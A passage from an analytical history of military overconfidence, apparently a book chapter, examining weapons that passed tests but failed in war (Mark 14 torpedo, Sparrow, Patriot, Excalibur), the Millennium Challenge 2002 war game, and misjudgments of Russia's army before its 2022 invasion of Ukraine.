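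Israel's attack of October 8 is the best evidence that surprise was not the whole problem. Reserves had arrived by then, and the army had fought the missile teams for two days, yet it still sent tanks forward with little support. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) goes further and suggests that the first battles might have gone no better, or even worse, if Israel had received a timely warning and fully deployed its forces. It also cites a study by the Israeli military's historical division, which found that the air force had ignored major changes in Egypt when making its plans. Murray (2014), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, likewise puts less weight on when the Arab armies attacked than on how they fought.

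With two days' warning, however, the air force would have had time to attack the missile batteries first, and the reserve divisions could have brought the artillery they left behind in the rush. This would probably have reduced Israel's losses, but the army would still have gone to war believing that tanks could defeat infantry by themselves.

### Was the tank finished?

After the war, many commentators concluded that guided missiles had made the tank obsolete, and some said the same of ground-attack aircraft. They were generalizing from the first few days of fighting in the Sinai, much as Israel had generalized from the Six-Day War of 1967.

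The CIA's 1975 study found that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 percent of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Sagger missiles had definitely destroyed 8 and might have destroyed up to 29 others. The sample probably understates their effect, because it left out damaged tanks that the Israelis had repaired and wrecks in Egyptian hands, many of which Saggers had probably hit. Anti-tank missiles were the main cause of Israeli tank losses in the first two or three days. But a weapon that works very well against tanks without infantry or artillery support may be much less effective when they have both.

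Armies kept their tanks and gave them better protection. By 1982 Israel had fitted some of its tanks with *reactive armor*, blocks of explosive that explode when a missile hits and weaken its effect. In 1991 tanks led the ground attack on the Iraqi army.

The CIA thought it "probably safe to say" that no large, modern army would again use unsupported tanks against massed infantry. But on New Year's Eve 1994, Russian armored columns drove into the Chechen capital, Grozny, with too little infantry, and Chechen fighters destroyed many of their vehicles with RPG-7s and similar rockets.

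### India and the PL-15 in May 2025

Reports about an air battle between India and Pakistan describe a related mistake. In May 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. In response, Pakistani J-10 fighters fired Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles and shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales.

In the Reuters report *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, Shah and Patel (2025) blamed the loss on faulty Indian intelligence about the missile's range. The pilots thought they were safe beyond about 150 kilometers, a figure associated with the export version, according to The Aviationist (2025). Pakistani officials said the shot came from about 200 kilometers away, and Indian officials thought the distance might have been greater. The Reuters report relied on two Indian and three Pakistani officials,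 as Dawn notes, and only the Pakistanis had an obvious interest in praising Pakistan's weapons.

The Indian government did not comment on the alleged intelligence failure, and at the time of the report it had not acknowledged losing a Rafale. Indian officials disputed Pakistan's claim to have disrupted their systems with electronic attacks. General Anil Chauhan, the head of India's armed forces, had said in late May that India lost aircraft, but he did not say how many. He attributed the losses to tactical mistakes, which he said the air force had corrected before flying again two days later.

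The missile's true range is still unclear. Missile Matters' *Operation Sindoor* reports that debris points to the export version, the PL-15E. If so, either that version flies farther than its published range, or the officials have overstated the distance. A missile's range also depends on how high and fast the launching aircraft is flying.

If the Reuters account is right, India knew about the missile but had the wrong figure for its range. In 1973, Israel had fairly good information about the Sagger and the SA-6 but did not change its tactics to meet them. India's mistaken estimate may have affected where its pilots flew, but India would very likely have attacked anyway, because it was retaliating for the killings in Kashmir.

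## Weapons that passed their tests and failed in combat

India had to estimate the range of Pakistan's missiles without testing them. Armed forces can test their own weapons before a war, but they have often concluded too much from the results. American submarines went to war in 1941 with a torpedo that had done well in trials but then repeatedly failed against Japanese ships. A missile that succeeded in 57 percent of the US Navy's production tests succeeded in only 13 percent of firings over Vietnam.

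### What a test can establish

Suppose a missile has a fixed chance *R* of working on each firing, independent of the others. Its chance of working *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. A missile that works 55 percent of the time will pass five trials out of five about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five straight successes are therefore good evidence that a missile works at least 55 percent of the time, which statisticians call a lower limit of 55 percent at 95 percent confidence. But a missile that fails one time in three would still pass all five trials 13 percent of the time.

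Quality Digest gives the number of successes needed, with no failures, as *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the reliability to be shown. Showing 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 29 successes without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4), or 46 trials if there is one failure. Arland's rocket hit 27 of 30 targets on the range, which showed a reliability of at least 76 percent at the same confidence level.

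Even 29 successes prove little about war if every trial took place under the same easy conditions. Suppose an engineer sees a 30 percent chance that a torpedo has a flaw that appears only in cold water, where it would spoil half of all shots. The navy fires 29 torpedoes in warm water, and all of them work. A flawed design would have passed this test as easily as a sound one, so the engineer should still put the chance of a flaw at 30 percent. Five successes in cold water would reduce it to about 1 percent:

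(0.3 × 0.5⁵) / (0.3 × 0.5⁵ + 0.7) = 0.013

Tests commonly mislead in five ways:

- There are too few trials, usually because the weapon is expensive.
- The conditions are gentle, with new equipment, good weather and a target that moves predictably.
- The crews are experts, like those who set the prewar records with the Norden bombsight.
- No enemy responds. In Britain's tank exercises, colored flags stood in for anti-tank guns.
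- The test measures the wrong thing. The US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun achieved high speeds and long ranges in trials, but its barrel wore out quickly and it fired slowly. The navy canceled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*.

An *operational test*, in which ordinary users try a weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat, can correct some of this. The National Academies point out that statisticians have long had methods for planning efficient tests that cover many different circumstances. But no test can include everything an enemy will think of later. (Testing AI systems raises similar problems, which come up in "Lessons that carry over to untested military AI".)

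### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the newest American submarine torpedo in 1941, was supposed to pass under a ship and explode several feet below the keel, where the hull had little protection. A magnetic sensor was meant to detect the ship and set off the warhead, and a contact exploder was meant to set it off if the torpedo struck the ship's side.

Each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and American factories could not make nearly enough of them. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) explains that the navy therefore never tested production torpedoes against a real target before the war. The navy fired practice torpedoes with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor and counted a run as successful if the torpedo passed under the ship, so a torpedo that ran much too deep could have passed the test.

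On December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired twelve torpedoes at four ships without a hit. Other captains had similar results. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedoes, blamed the captains, and some lost their commands. That explanation was hard to disprove because a few captains were timid or incompetent.

In mid-1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes into nets and found that the torpedoes ran about ten feet deeper than set. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes. At $160,000 per torpedo, 29 live test shots would have cost $4.64 million, less than 4 percent of the cost of the torpedoes already fired.

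Correcting the depth exposed a second fault, which made many torpedoes explode too early. On April 9, 1943, the *Tunney* fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven that would have hit exploded before reaching their targets. Captains asked to switch off the magnetic sensor, and the navy refused. According to NavWeaps, many switched it off anyway once they were out of sight of land. Some then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes, which made the navy's records less useful for finding the fault. Lockwood got permission to disable the sensor in June 1943.

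With the sensor off, the navy discovered that the contact exploder was faulty too. On July 24 Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit of the *Tinosa* attacked the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Two torpedoes from his first salvo exploded and stopped the ship, according to the Submarine Force Museum. He then fired one torpedo after another at the motionless tanker from a nearly perfect position, but it did not sink. RealClearHistory's *U.S. Struggled With Faulty Torpedoes in WW II* (2019) counts fifteen torpedoes fired, twelve hits and one explosion. Daspit's patrol report lists two explosions, but by either count most of the torpedoes that hit were duds.

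Lockwood's men then dropped torpedoes from a height and fired others at cliffs. They found that the contact exploder was most likely to fail when a well-aimed torpedo hit the target squarely. Captains aimed for slanting hits until the navy fixed the exploder in September 1943, 21 months after the *Sargo*'s failure. The Mark 14 then became very reliable, though the navy never fully eliminated its tendency to run in circles.

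### The Sparrow over Vietnam

The Sparrow was the main long-range missile of the American F-4 fighter. It was guided in the same way as the SA-6, but by a radar in the fighter. Its designers meant it for large bombers flying high and straight, but pilots over North Vietnam fired it at small fighters that turned sharply at low altitude.

In 1968 the navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles missed so often. His team's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) traced the Sparrow's performance through four steps, all of which had to go right.

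| | Production tests | Practice firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile's motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew launches the missile correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze sets off the warhead | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All four steps | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The bottom row is the product of the other four. The chance of success fell by 60 percent between the production tests and the practice firings, and by a further 43 percent in combat. Much of the problem therefore appeared in practice, with no enemy shooting back. The production tests concentrated on the missile, but the missile also depended on a radar and computer in the aircraft. The newest version of these ran for only five to ten hours between failures.

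Combat mainly exposed problems with the crews and the rocket motor. Pilots often fired when the target was outside the missile's reach, partly because the fighter's computer calculated the limits for a bomber that did not turn. They also had to look down at their instruments during a dogfight. The Sparrow took about 5.2 seconds to get ready and leave the aircraft, enough time for a fighter flying at 900 kilometers an hour to cover 1.3 kilometers. Many squadrons were also busy bombing ground targets and had little time to practice.

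The navy and the air force had studied their missiles' performance repeatedly since 1965, and several reports had made the same recommendations with little effect. During the Ault team's study, the navy fired another twelve Sparrows in combat and shot down nothing with them. The team recommended more training, better maintenance, and putting reliability ahead of new features. It warned that these changes would still not make the Sparrow a true dogfight missile. In 1969 the navy opened the fighter school known as Topgun.

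The Sparrow missile improved slowly. According to CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, 27 of 340 Sparrows (8 percent) hit their targets in the bombing campaign of 1965-68, and the rate was 11 percent in 1972-73. Newer versions reached 51 percent in the Gulf War of 1991, against a much weaker air force.

### Patriot against the Scuds

The Patriot missile system began as a defense against aircraft. By 1990 the US Army was adapting it to stop short-range Soviet missiles, which flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second, but Iraq's modified Scud flew at 6,500 to 7,200. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the army had only three of the Patriot missiles with the new warhead and fuze for this job. Engineers changed the software in less than a week, and factories delivered about 600 of the new missiles to the region by the end of January 1991, which left little time for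 testing.

The army's project manager for Patriot later claimed success against about 70 percent of the Scuds it engaged (more than 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel). He counted an engagement as a success if Patriot destroyed or disabled the Scud's warhead or pushed it outside the defended area. GAO found in April 1992 that his evidence did not support the claim. One source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, and some Patriot units had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Another was a draft report that covered only a third of the Saudi engagements. It counted a warhead as destroyed whenever nobody reported damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any.

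Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied heavily on television footage to argue that Patriot had destroyed no warheads. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that he identified 31 attempted interceptions and judged 24 of them clear misses. In the other seven, the explosion hid the Scud, and he thought Patriot had hit the missile in two or three of those without destroying its warhead.

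Experts told the auditors that television footage could not support this conclusion either. Ordinary cameras recorded 30 frames a second, while the army used 120 to 250 for its own tests. The missiles could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between frames, and a single camera could not show how far apart they were. Some tapes may also have combined footage of different engagements.

In September 1992 GAO reported strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in about 9 percent of engagements. It found weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The army had not collected the data needed to judge the rest, so neither 9 nor 25 percent can be taken as Patriot's success rate. The army's figure of 70 percent was almost certainly too high, but nobody can say by how much.

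The deadliest failure had a clearer cause. On February 25, 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot computer there measured time in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic cannot represent exactly, so a tiny error grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 100 hours the computer was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels about 700 meters in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. A short test would not have revealed the problem, but army officials had learned of a loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks before the attack, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

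Patriot may still have been useful politically. Even if it was not hitting Scuds, its presence reassured Israelis while the United States was urging their government to stay out of the war.

### Guided shells under jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. It was well established before the war in Ukraine, but it had never faced an enemy as good at jamming as Russia. In early 2023 more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. Within months the rate fell below 10 percent, and Ukrainian gunners largely stopped using the shells.

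The assessments blamed jamming, but they also noted that Ukraine fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody saw where many of them landed. Some guided shells from other countries also became less accurate, even though they did not use GPS, and Ukrainian officials could not explain why. The size of the drop in accuracy is therefore uncertain, and jamming may not account for all of the drop.

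Ukraine began using the JDAM, a satellite-guided bomb, in February 2023. Its accuracy dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by up to three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* notes that American documents leaked in April had already raised concerns about jamming. The United States delivered an improved version in May, Russia responded with more jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The hit rate was still above 60 percent for much of the year.

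A smaller bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time when Ukrainian aircraft dropped it in combat, but a version launched from the ground by rocket proved ineffective.

Excalibur's decline differs from the Mark 14's failure, because the shell worked well at first and the enemy then learned to defeat it. A hit rate measured in January was a poor guide to July, however many shells Ukraine had fired. (Russia's missiles had failures of their own, which come up in "Strength on paper: Russia's army before 2022".)

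### Millennium Challenge 2002

Armed forces use war games to test plans they cannot try in peacetime. In July and August 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, its largest joint experiment until then, which cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 people. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, said the purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with better information and coordinated strikes. The American side was called Blue, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of Red, an imaginary enemy in the Persian Gulf.

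Blue moved its fleet into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, using explosive speedboats and missiles launched from the shore, aircraft and commercial ships. The simulated battle lasted about ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* puts Blue's losses at sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

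The controllers restored most of the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper objected in a classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He wrote that they had ruled only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they based their decision on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise".

There were good reasons to restart the exercise, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part and real parachute drops had to happen on schedule. The simulation had also favored Red by preventing Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer recalculated the result without any hits by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

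Later events did more to spoil the experiment. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers took over Red's decisions from July 29. They switched off air defenses along Blue's routes and banned Red's chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, the controllers ordered Red's forces on two of them to surrender. Blue's surveillance never found Red's commander, so the controllers gave Blue his location. Blue also fired 117 ship-based interceptors, although at most 50 suitable missiles would have existed at the time of the scenario.

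Joint Forces Command nevertheless called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". It was large, but its later stages could not show whether the concept would work against an enemy free to make his own choices. Red's initial success was also only one battle in a computer model, so it did not prove that a real fleet would sink in ten minutes. It did give the military a good reason to run that attack again with different defenses. (Iran's resistance to a stronger attacker comes up in "The war on Iran since February 2026 and belief in AI-assisted air power".)

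### The limits of these cases

Most of these failures weakened a war effort but did not start a war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion. There is no sign that American leaders escalated in Vietnam because they trusted the Sparrow, or that the coalition would have left Iraq in Kuwait if it had known Patriot's real success rate.

Millennium Challenge is the most plausible exception, since the United States invaded Iraq seven months later with a small, fast-moving force. But Red was much more like Iran than Iraq. Iraq had no comparable way to attack the fleet, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. A fairer game might have made American leaders more cautious about the Persian Gulf without changing their minds about Iraq.

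A list of failures also leaves out the weapons that worked. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products* concludes that American weapons generally performed very well in 1991, though Patriot did less well than first reported. POGO's *High Tech Weapons In Desert Storm*, from a watchdog group critical of military spending, largely concedes this but adds that the Iraqi army was a weak opponent.

Commanders can also distrust a weapon for too long after it has failed. The American Mark 13 air-launched torpedo did so badly at the battle of Midway in June 1942 that the navy reduced the number of torpedo bombers on its carriers. Engineers had largely fixed the torpedo by mid-1944, but Cox thinks the shortage of torpedo bombers helped more Japanese ships escape at the battle of the Philippine Sea that June.

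Japan's Type 93 torpedo did far better than American experts expected. The Japanese navy had fewer ships than the Americans and planned to make up for this with torpedo attacks at night. It spent more than a decade learning to use compressed oxygen safely, and tested live torpedoes on real ships. In 1940 an informant described the Type 93 to the American naval attaché in Tokyo, but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it believed Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America's. The Type 93 could travel 22 nautical miles, and it sank American ships whose crews thought they were out of range. More than 3,100 American sailors died in these attacks.

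## Strength on paper: Russia's army before 2022

Nobody can test a whole army before a war, so observers judge it by its equipment, its budget, its exercises and the reforms its government announces. Before February 2022 Russia looked strong by all of these measures. Its leaders planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days, and many Western officials and analysts expected a quick Russian victory too. But Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from around the city after about five weeks.

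The mistake was to infer an army's fighting power from its equipment and exercises. Fighting power also depends on whether fuel reaches the front, whether junior officers know what to do when a plan fails, whether commanders receive honest reports, and how well the enemy fights. This mistake helped lead Moscow to start the war, and in the West it affected how much help Ukraine was given.

### Rearmament after 2008

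Russia defeated Georgia within days in August 2008, but its forces performed poorly. The defense minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, then began reforms known as the New Look. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the cost at $150 billion to $180 billion a year, about 4 percent of Russia's economy. Those two figures are consistent only if the first allows for Russia's low prices. At market exchange rates, 4 percent of the economy was roughly half as much.

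Russia spent the money on new fighter-bombers, ship-launched cruise missiles and better equipment for jamming radar and radio. The army recruited more professional soldiers and formed *battalion tactical groups*, units of about 800 troops that combined infantry, tanks, artillery and air defense. The defense ministry also reported that a rising share of equipment was "modern", but that label could include upgraded Soviet designs, and the figure did not measure whether crews could use the equipment.

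Large exercises seemed to confirm the progress. Zapad 2021, held a few months before the invasion, showed that Russia could move a large force a long way, and one analyst wrote that it was "not just military theater". But the organizers had scripted few obstacles, so the exercise was a poor guide to how commanders would cope with an enemy who upset their plans.

Russia's recent wars were also limited evidence of its military strength. It took Crimea in 2014 against almost no resistance. In Syria, Syrians did most of the fighting on the ground, while Russian aircraft flew 70 to 80 sorties a day. The research organization RAND reported in January 2022 that 92 percent of Russia's air force pilots had recent combat experience in Syria, but that they had little experience of flying through hostile air defenses. The new Russian air force was therefore largely untested against an enemy able to respond.

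The war in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, came closer to a real test of Russia's army. On July 11, 2014, Russian artillery killed more than 30 Ukrainian soldiers near the village of Zelenopillya and destroyed two battalions' worth of vehicles. But the front hardly moved after February 2015. Cohen and O'Brien credit this mainly to Ukrainian improvements, while other analysts thought Moscow had chosen to keep the conflict going at a low level. If Moscow was not trying to advance, the lack of movement is weak evidence about whether it could have.

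### The ten-day plan

The most detailed account of what Moscow expected is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. It draws on captured Russian orders and on data from Ukraine's general staff, much of which is still secret. Two of its four authors, including the Ukrainian general Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and all four ask readers to treat the study as testimony.

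According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Russia planned to invade over ten days and annex Ukraine by August 2022. Missiles and aircraft would hit air defenses, airfields and headquarters while columns of troops raced to the cities. Special services would kill or capture the country's leaders. A timetable captured near Kyiv had one Russian tank army mopping up "individual scattered units" by the tenth day. Some troops had received orders months before the invasion to expect nine months away from their barracks, so Moscow expected a short war followed by a longer occupation.

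The plan rested on four assumptions:

- Speed would make any foreign response irrelevant.
- Once Ukraine's leaders were gone, pro-Russian Ukrainians would support the occupation.
- Control of heating, electricity and money would keep the apathetic majority quiet.
- The Russian army could beat the Ukrainian army in battle.

The second and third assumptions drew on surveys used by the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. In these surveys, Ukrainians appeared politically apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. That may have been accurate in peacetime, but people who distrust their president may still fight an invader. President Vladimir Putin had his own reasons to believe the surveys, having claimed in a July 2021 essay that Ukrainians and Russians shared one civilization.

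Intelligence officers also had little reason to correct him. The British specialist Mark Galeotti warned in 2016 that they felt pressure to "sugarcoat" their reports for the president (cited in Renz, 2023, *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*).

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told foreign counterparts that the modernized army he commanded was "the second most powerful Army in the world". Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that his assurances did much to make the special services confident in the plan.

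Judging by its preparations, Russia was probably influenced more by contempt for Ukraine's will to resist than by faith in its new weapons. Commanders sent troops along the roads in long columns, with riot-control units to follow, and many soldiers arrived in Ukrainian towns with unloaded weapons. The planners spared power stations and railways, which they wanted for the occupation, and assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops. Russian officers sent personal messages urging Ukrainian generals to surrender. Russia would have prepared for more fighting if it had expected to need its best weapons against a determined enemy. It treated its modernized army more as a guarantee that any Ukrainians who did resist would lose.

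Only a few officials drew up the invasion plan, and apparently nobody had the job of challenging it. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that the captured orders included no alternative course of action and no points at which commanders were to check whether the plan was working. They consider these omissions more damaging than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society.

A more accurate forecast might well have prevented an invasion on this scale. Putin wanted to control Ukraine for reasons that had little to do with weapons, but he could have kept up the pressure in the Donbas with far smaller losses. Like Arland's cabinet, he could have been right about who was stronger and still wrong to attack. But he kept fighting after the quick victory did not come, so he may have been willing to accept much heavier losses than he had expected. This is weak evidence of what he would have chosen beforehand,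 because by then a retreat could have threatened his position.

### The first weeks

Russia's deception worked well at first. Ukraine kept about half of its maneuver forces in the Donbas, where it expected the main attack, and began moving troops toward Kyiv only about seven hours before the invasion. North of the capital, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians by 12 to 1.

But Moscow had also hidden its plans from its own army. Even some senior officers in the general staff learned of the invasion only days before it began, and most units received their orders with a day or less to prepare. They set out short of ammunition, fuel, food and usable maps. Some maps were so old that whole towns were missing. Units took the same roads and blocked one another.

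Many Russian troops had no working communications, so they could not report what was happening or receive new instructions. When soldiers stopped to ask civilians where they were, Ukrainians passed on their position and artillery fired at them. Russian jamming, which Western analysts had rated among the best in the world, was poorly coordinated with Russia's other systems. Zabrodskyi and colleagues conclude that massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades did more to stop the drive on Kyiv than the anti-tank missiles that became famous at the time.

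Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, in two waves of ten helicopters on the first day of the invasion. Ukrainian artillery and a counterattack with armored vehicles drove them off. The Russians captured the airfield the next day, but by then the damage and delay had ruled out flying in a force to take the capital by surprise.

The air force also began well but followed up poorly. In the first 48 hours of the invasion, the Russians struck about 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed air-defense sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones. Their target lists included places that had not been military positions for years. When a mobile launcher moved, they often added its new location to the list without deleting the old one, so missiles arrived too late or hit empty ground.

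The Russians also tended to assume that a strike had succeeded unless they had direct evidence otherwise. Ukrainians exploited this by photographing bomb damage at airfields, printing the pictures on sheets, and stretching them over new aircraft shelters. Some Russians concluded that the fighters they kept meeting must be flying from underground hangars.

Russia's early strikes temporarily weakened Ukraine's air defenses. Ukrainians shot down only 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles in the first phase of the war, because their launchers were on the move and out of contact, but the rate later rose to between 40 and 60 percent. Russian aircraft flew without jamming pods in the opening days because commanders believed the air defenses were gone. When pilots later flew low to hunt for launchers, soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles shot many of them down. CNA's *Lessons from Ukraine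 about Russian Combat Air Strengths and Limitations* (2023) describes Russia's failure to win control of the air as a defining feature of the war and a surprise to most analysts, including Ukrainians.

American officials reported high failure rates among Russian guided missiles in the first weeks of the war but published no evidence. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that Russian weapons were largely effective. If that is right, prewar observers were less wrong about the equipment than about the people and organizations using it. Galamison and Petersen note in *Failures of the Russian Aerospace Forces in Ukraine* (2023) that some prewar sources had already described this problem in the air force, which had bought better reconnaissance and jamming equipment without learning to use it well in operations.

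Observers overrated the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. It is *hypersonic* (it flies at more than five times the speed of sound), and some prewar reports claimed that there was no defense against it. In May 2023 Ukraine announced that it had shot one down with a Patriot, and it has claimed many more since. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the Russian hypersonic missiles that got through did not do much more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. The US Army's disputed claims for Patriot in 1991 are a good reason to treat any count of interceptions with caution, but a single genuine interception would refute the claim that no defense existed.

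### What Western analysts predicted

American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade, but they largely shared Moscow's belief that it would win quickly. They thought the invasion "might take a few days longer" than the Russians expected, according to *The failures of Russian Aerospace Forces in the Russia–Ukraine war*. Two weeks before the attack, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

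Public forecasts were just as confident. In November 2021, CSIS published an article predicting that Kyiv would last only "a matter of hours". Another analyst thought Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes.

Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 articles, reports and interviews to find out how so many people had come to this view. They found that 10 to 20 analysts dominated the field, most of whom studied Russia's military. The major research institutes published fewer than five reports that examined a possible war from Ukraine's point of view. Analysts might cite weapons, numbers, doctrine, experience or politics, but few explained how they combined these into a forecast.

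They also applied different standards to the two countries. Many treated corruption as a serious weakness in Ukraine but hardly mentioned it in Russia's army. They counted Russian experience in Syria as valuable, but discounted the eight years that Ukrainians had spent fighting Russian forces and their allies in the Donbas. In a foreword to the study, the historian Hew Strachan adds that British officers who trained Ukrainian troops had written reports on them, but that the government filed these as records of defense relations and did not use them to estimate how well Ukraine would fight.

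Counts of soldiers and weapons varied widely depending on what analysts included, as figures from Cohen and O'Brien's study and from Zabrodskyi and colleagues show.

| What is counted | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops on paper, 2020 | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft on paper | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Artillery guns at the start of the war | 2,433 | 1,176 | 2.1 to 1 |
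| Russia's assembled strike force and Ukraine's army | At most 100,000 | About 150,000 | 0.7 to 1 |

The last row should have worried anyone who expected Russia to conquer Ukraine, a country larger than France, quickly. But these totals don't show Russia's 12 to 1 advantage north of Kyiv, where it failed anyway. With better counts, forecasters would have been less confident, but they still couldn't have told from the counts who would win.

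### Was it the plan or the army?

Specialists on Russia's military have made two main replies. Renz, answering 2022 articles by Cohen and O'Brien, denies that experts agreed Russia would win quickly. Many had warned that Crimea and Syria proved little, and some thought Russia lacked the means to occupy Ukraine. She blames politicians and commentators, who ignored Russia before 2014 and then began describing Putin as a master strategist.

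This dispute is partly about who counts as an expert. Renz means people with Russian-language skills and a record of research on the subject, while Cohen and O'Brien include commentary in the major media. The two sides can also read the same article differently. For example, Cohen and O'Brien quote a January 2022 article that was far too confident in claiming Russia could do "almost anything" militarily, but was cautious about the politics and asked what kind of operation would bring lasting political gains.

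Renz also points out that morale and corruption are hard to measure, especially in a closed country, and that their effects vary from war to war. The same weaknesses had not stopped Russia in Crimea or Syria. This uncertainty is a good reason for analysts to give a wide range of outcomes, but not to leave these factors out.

Dougherty (2022), in *Strange Debacle*, argues that analysts misjudged Russia's plan more than its army. They expected Russia to follow its doctrine, but it did not appoint a single commander, and it often sent small units forward without the artillery and infantry that battalion tactical groups were supposed to provide. He thinks a limited attack on the Donbas, with one commander and troops who knew what was coming, would have gone much better, though it might still have failed.

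Cohen and O'Brien call this the "I made the right mistake" defense. They answer that poor logistics and exposed columns would have caused trouble under any plan, and that there is no sign the general staff objected to attacking on so many fronts. Before the war, analysts had considered the number of fronts one of Russia's advantages.

The air force is a useful test of the two explanations. It operated from bases inside Russia, so it escaped most of the confusion on the roads, and it began changing its tactics on the third day, but it still could not win control of the air. Overconfidence in the plan explains why it left its jamming pods behind at first, but its outdated target lists and its inability to find mobile launchers were weaknesses of the force itself.

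On the ground, the plan deserves more of the blame. In the south, where Ukraine had few troops, Russian forces took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the whole plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. People who predicted a quick victory therefore had reason to think it possible, but they should not have treated it as nearly certain. The plan also cannot be fully separated from the army, because Gerasimov helped develop it and the ability to plan realistically is part of an army's fighting power.

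Dougherty defends assuming that an enemy is competent, because overrating an enemy wastes resources while underrating one can lead to disaster. This makes sense when NATO plans its own defense, but much less when a government is deciding whether to arm another country. In January 2022 an article in *Foreign Policy* argued that Western weapons would make no difference to Ukraine because Russia would win too quickly. A cautious estimate of Russia's strength had become misleading, as had Britain's casualty forecasts of the 1930s.

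### Could Russia recover?

After the retreat from Kyiv, some commentators wondered whether Russia was a paper tiger. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) warned in April against drawing sweeping conclusions about Russian power from one bungled invasion. In June, Dougherty predicted that Russia's problems with supply and command would matter less when it was defending ground near its own border. He doubted that Ukraine could drive Russian forces out completely.

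Russian forces soon showed signs of recovery. By the tenth day of the war, their jamming was disrupting Ukrainian pilots' radios, navigation and radar. Once Russia concentrated on the Donbas, its artillery mattered more. The two sides had fired about the same amount for the first month and a half, but by June Ukraine was running out of ammunition and Russia was firing ten times as much.

Ukraine then took back large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson in the autumn of 2022, which made a Russian collapse seem more likely. Russia called up hundreds of thousands of men and built deep belts of mines and trenches in the south, and the Ukrainian offensive of 2023 failed to break through them. Russia also learned to jam Western guided shells, fitted old bombs with wings and guidance kits so aircraft could release them from a safer distance, and mass-produced attack drones based on an Iranian design.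 Many of these changes were fairly simple, and Russia could make them while the front held.

The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) put Russian-held territory at 18 percent of Ukraine, down from a peak of 27 percent, and argued that historians would call this a Russian victory if the war ended then. Russia had gained land, but it had set out to control the whole country within days.

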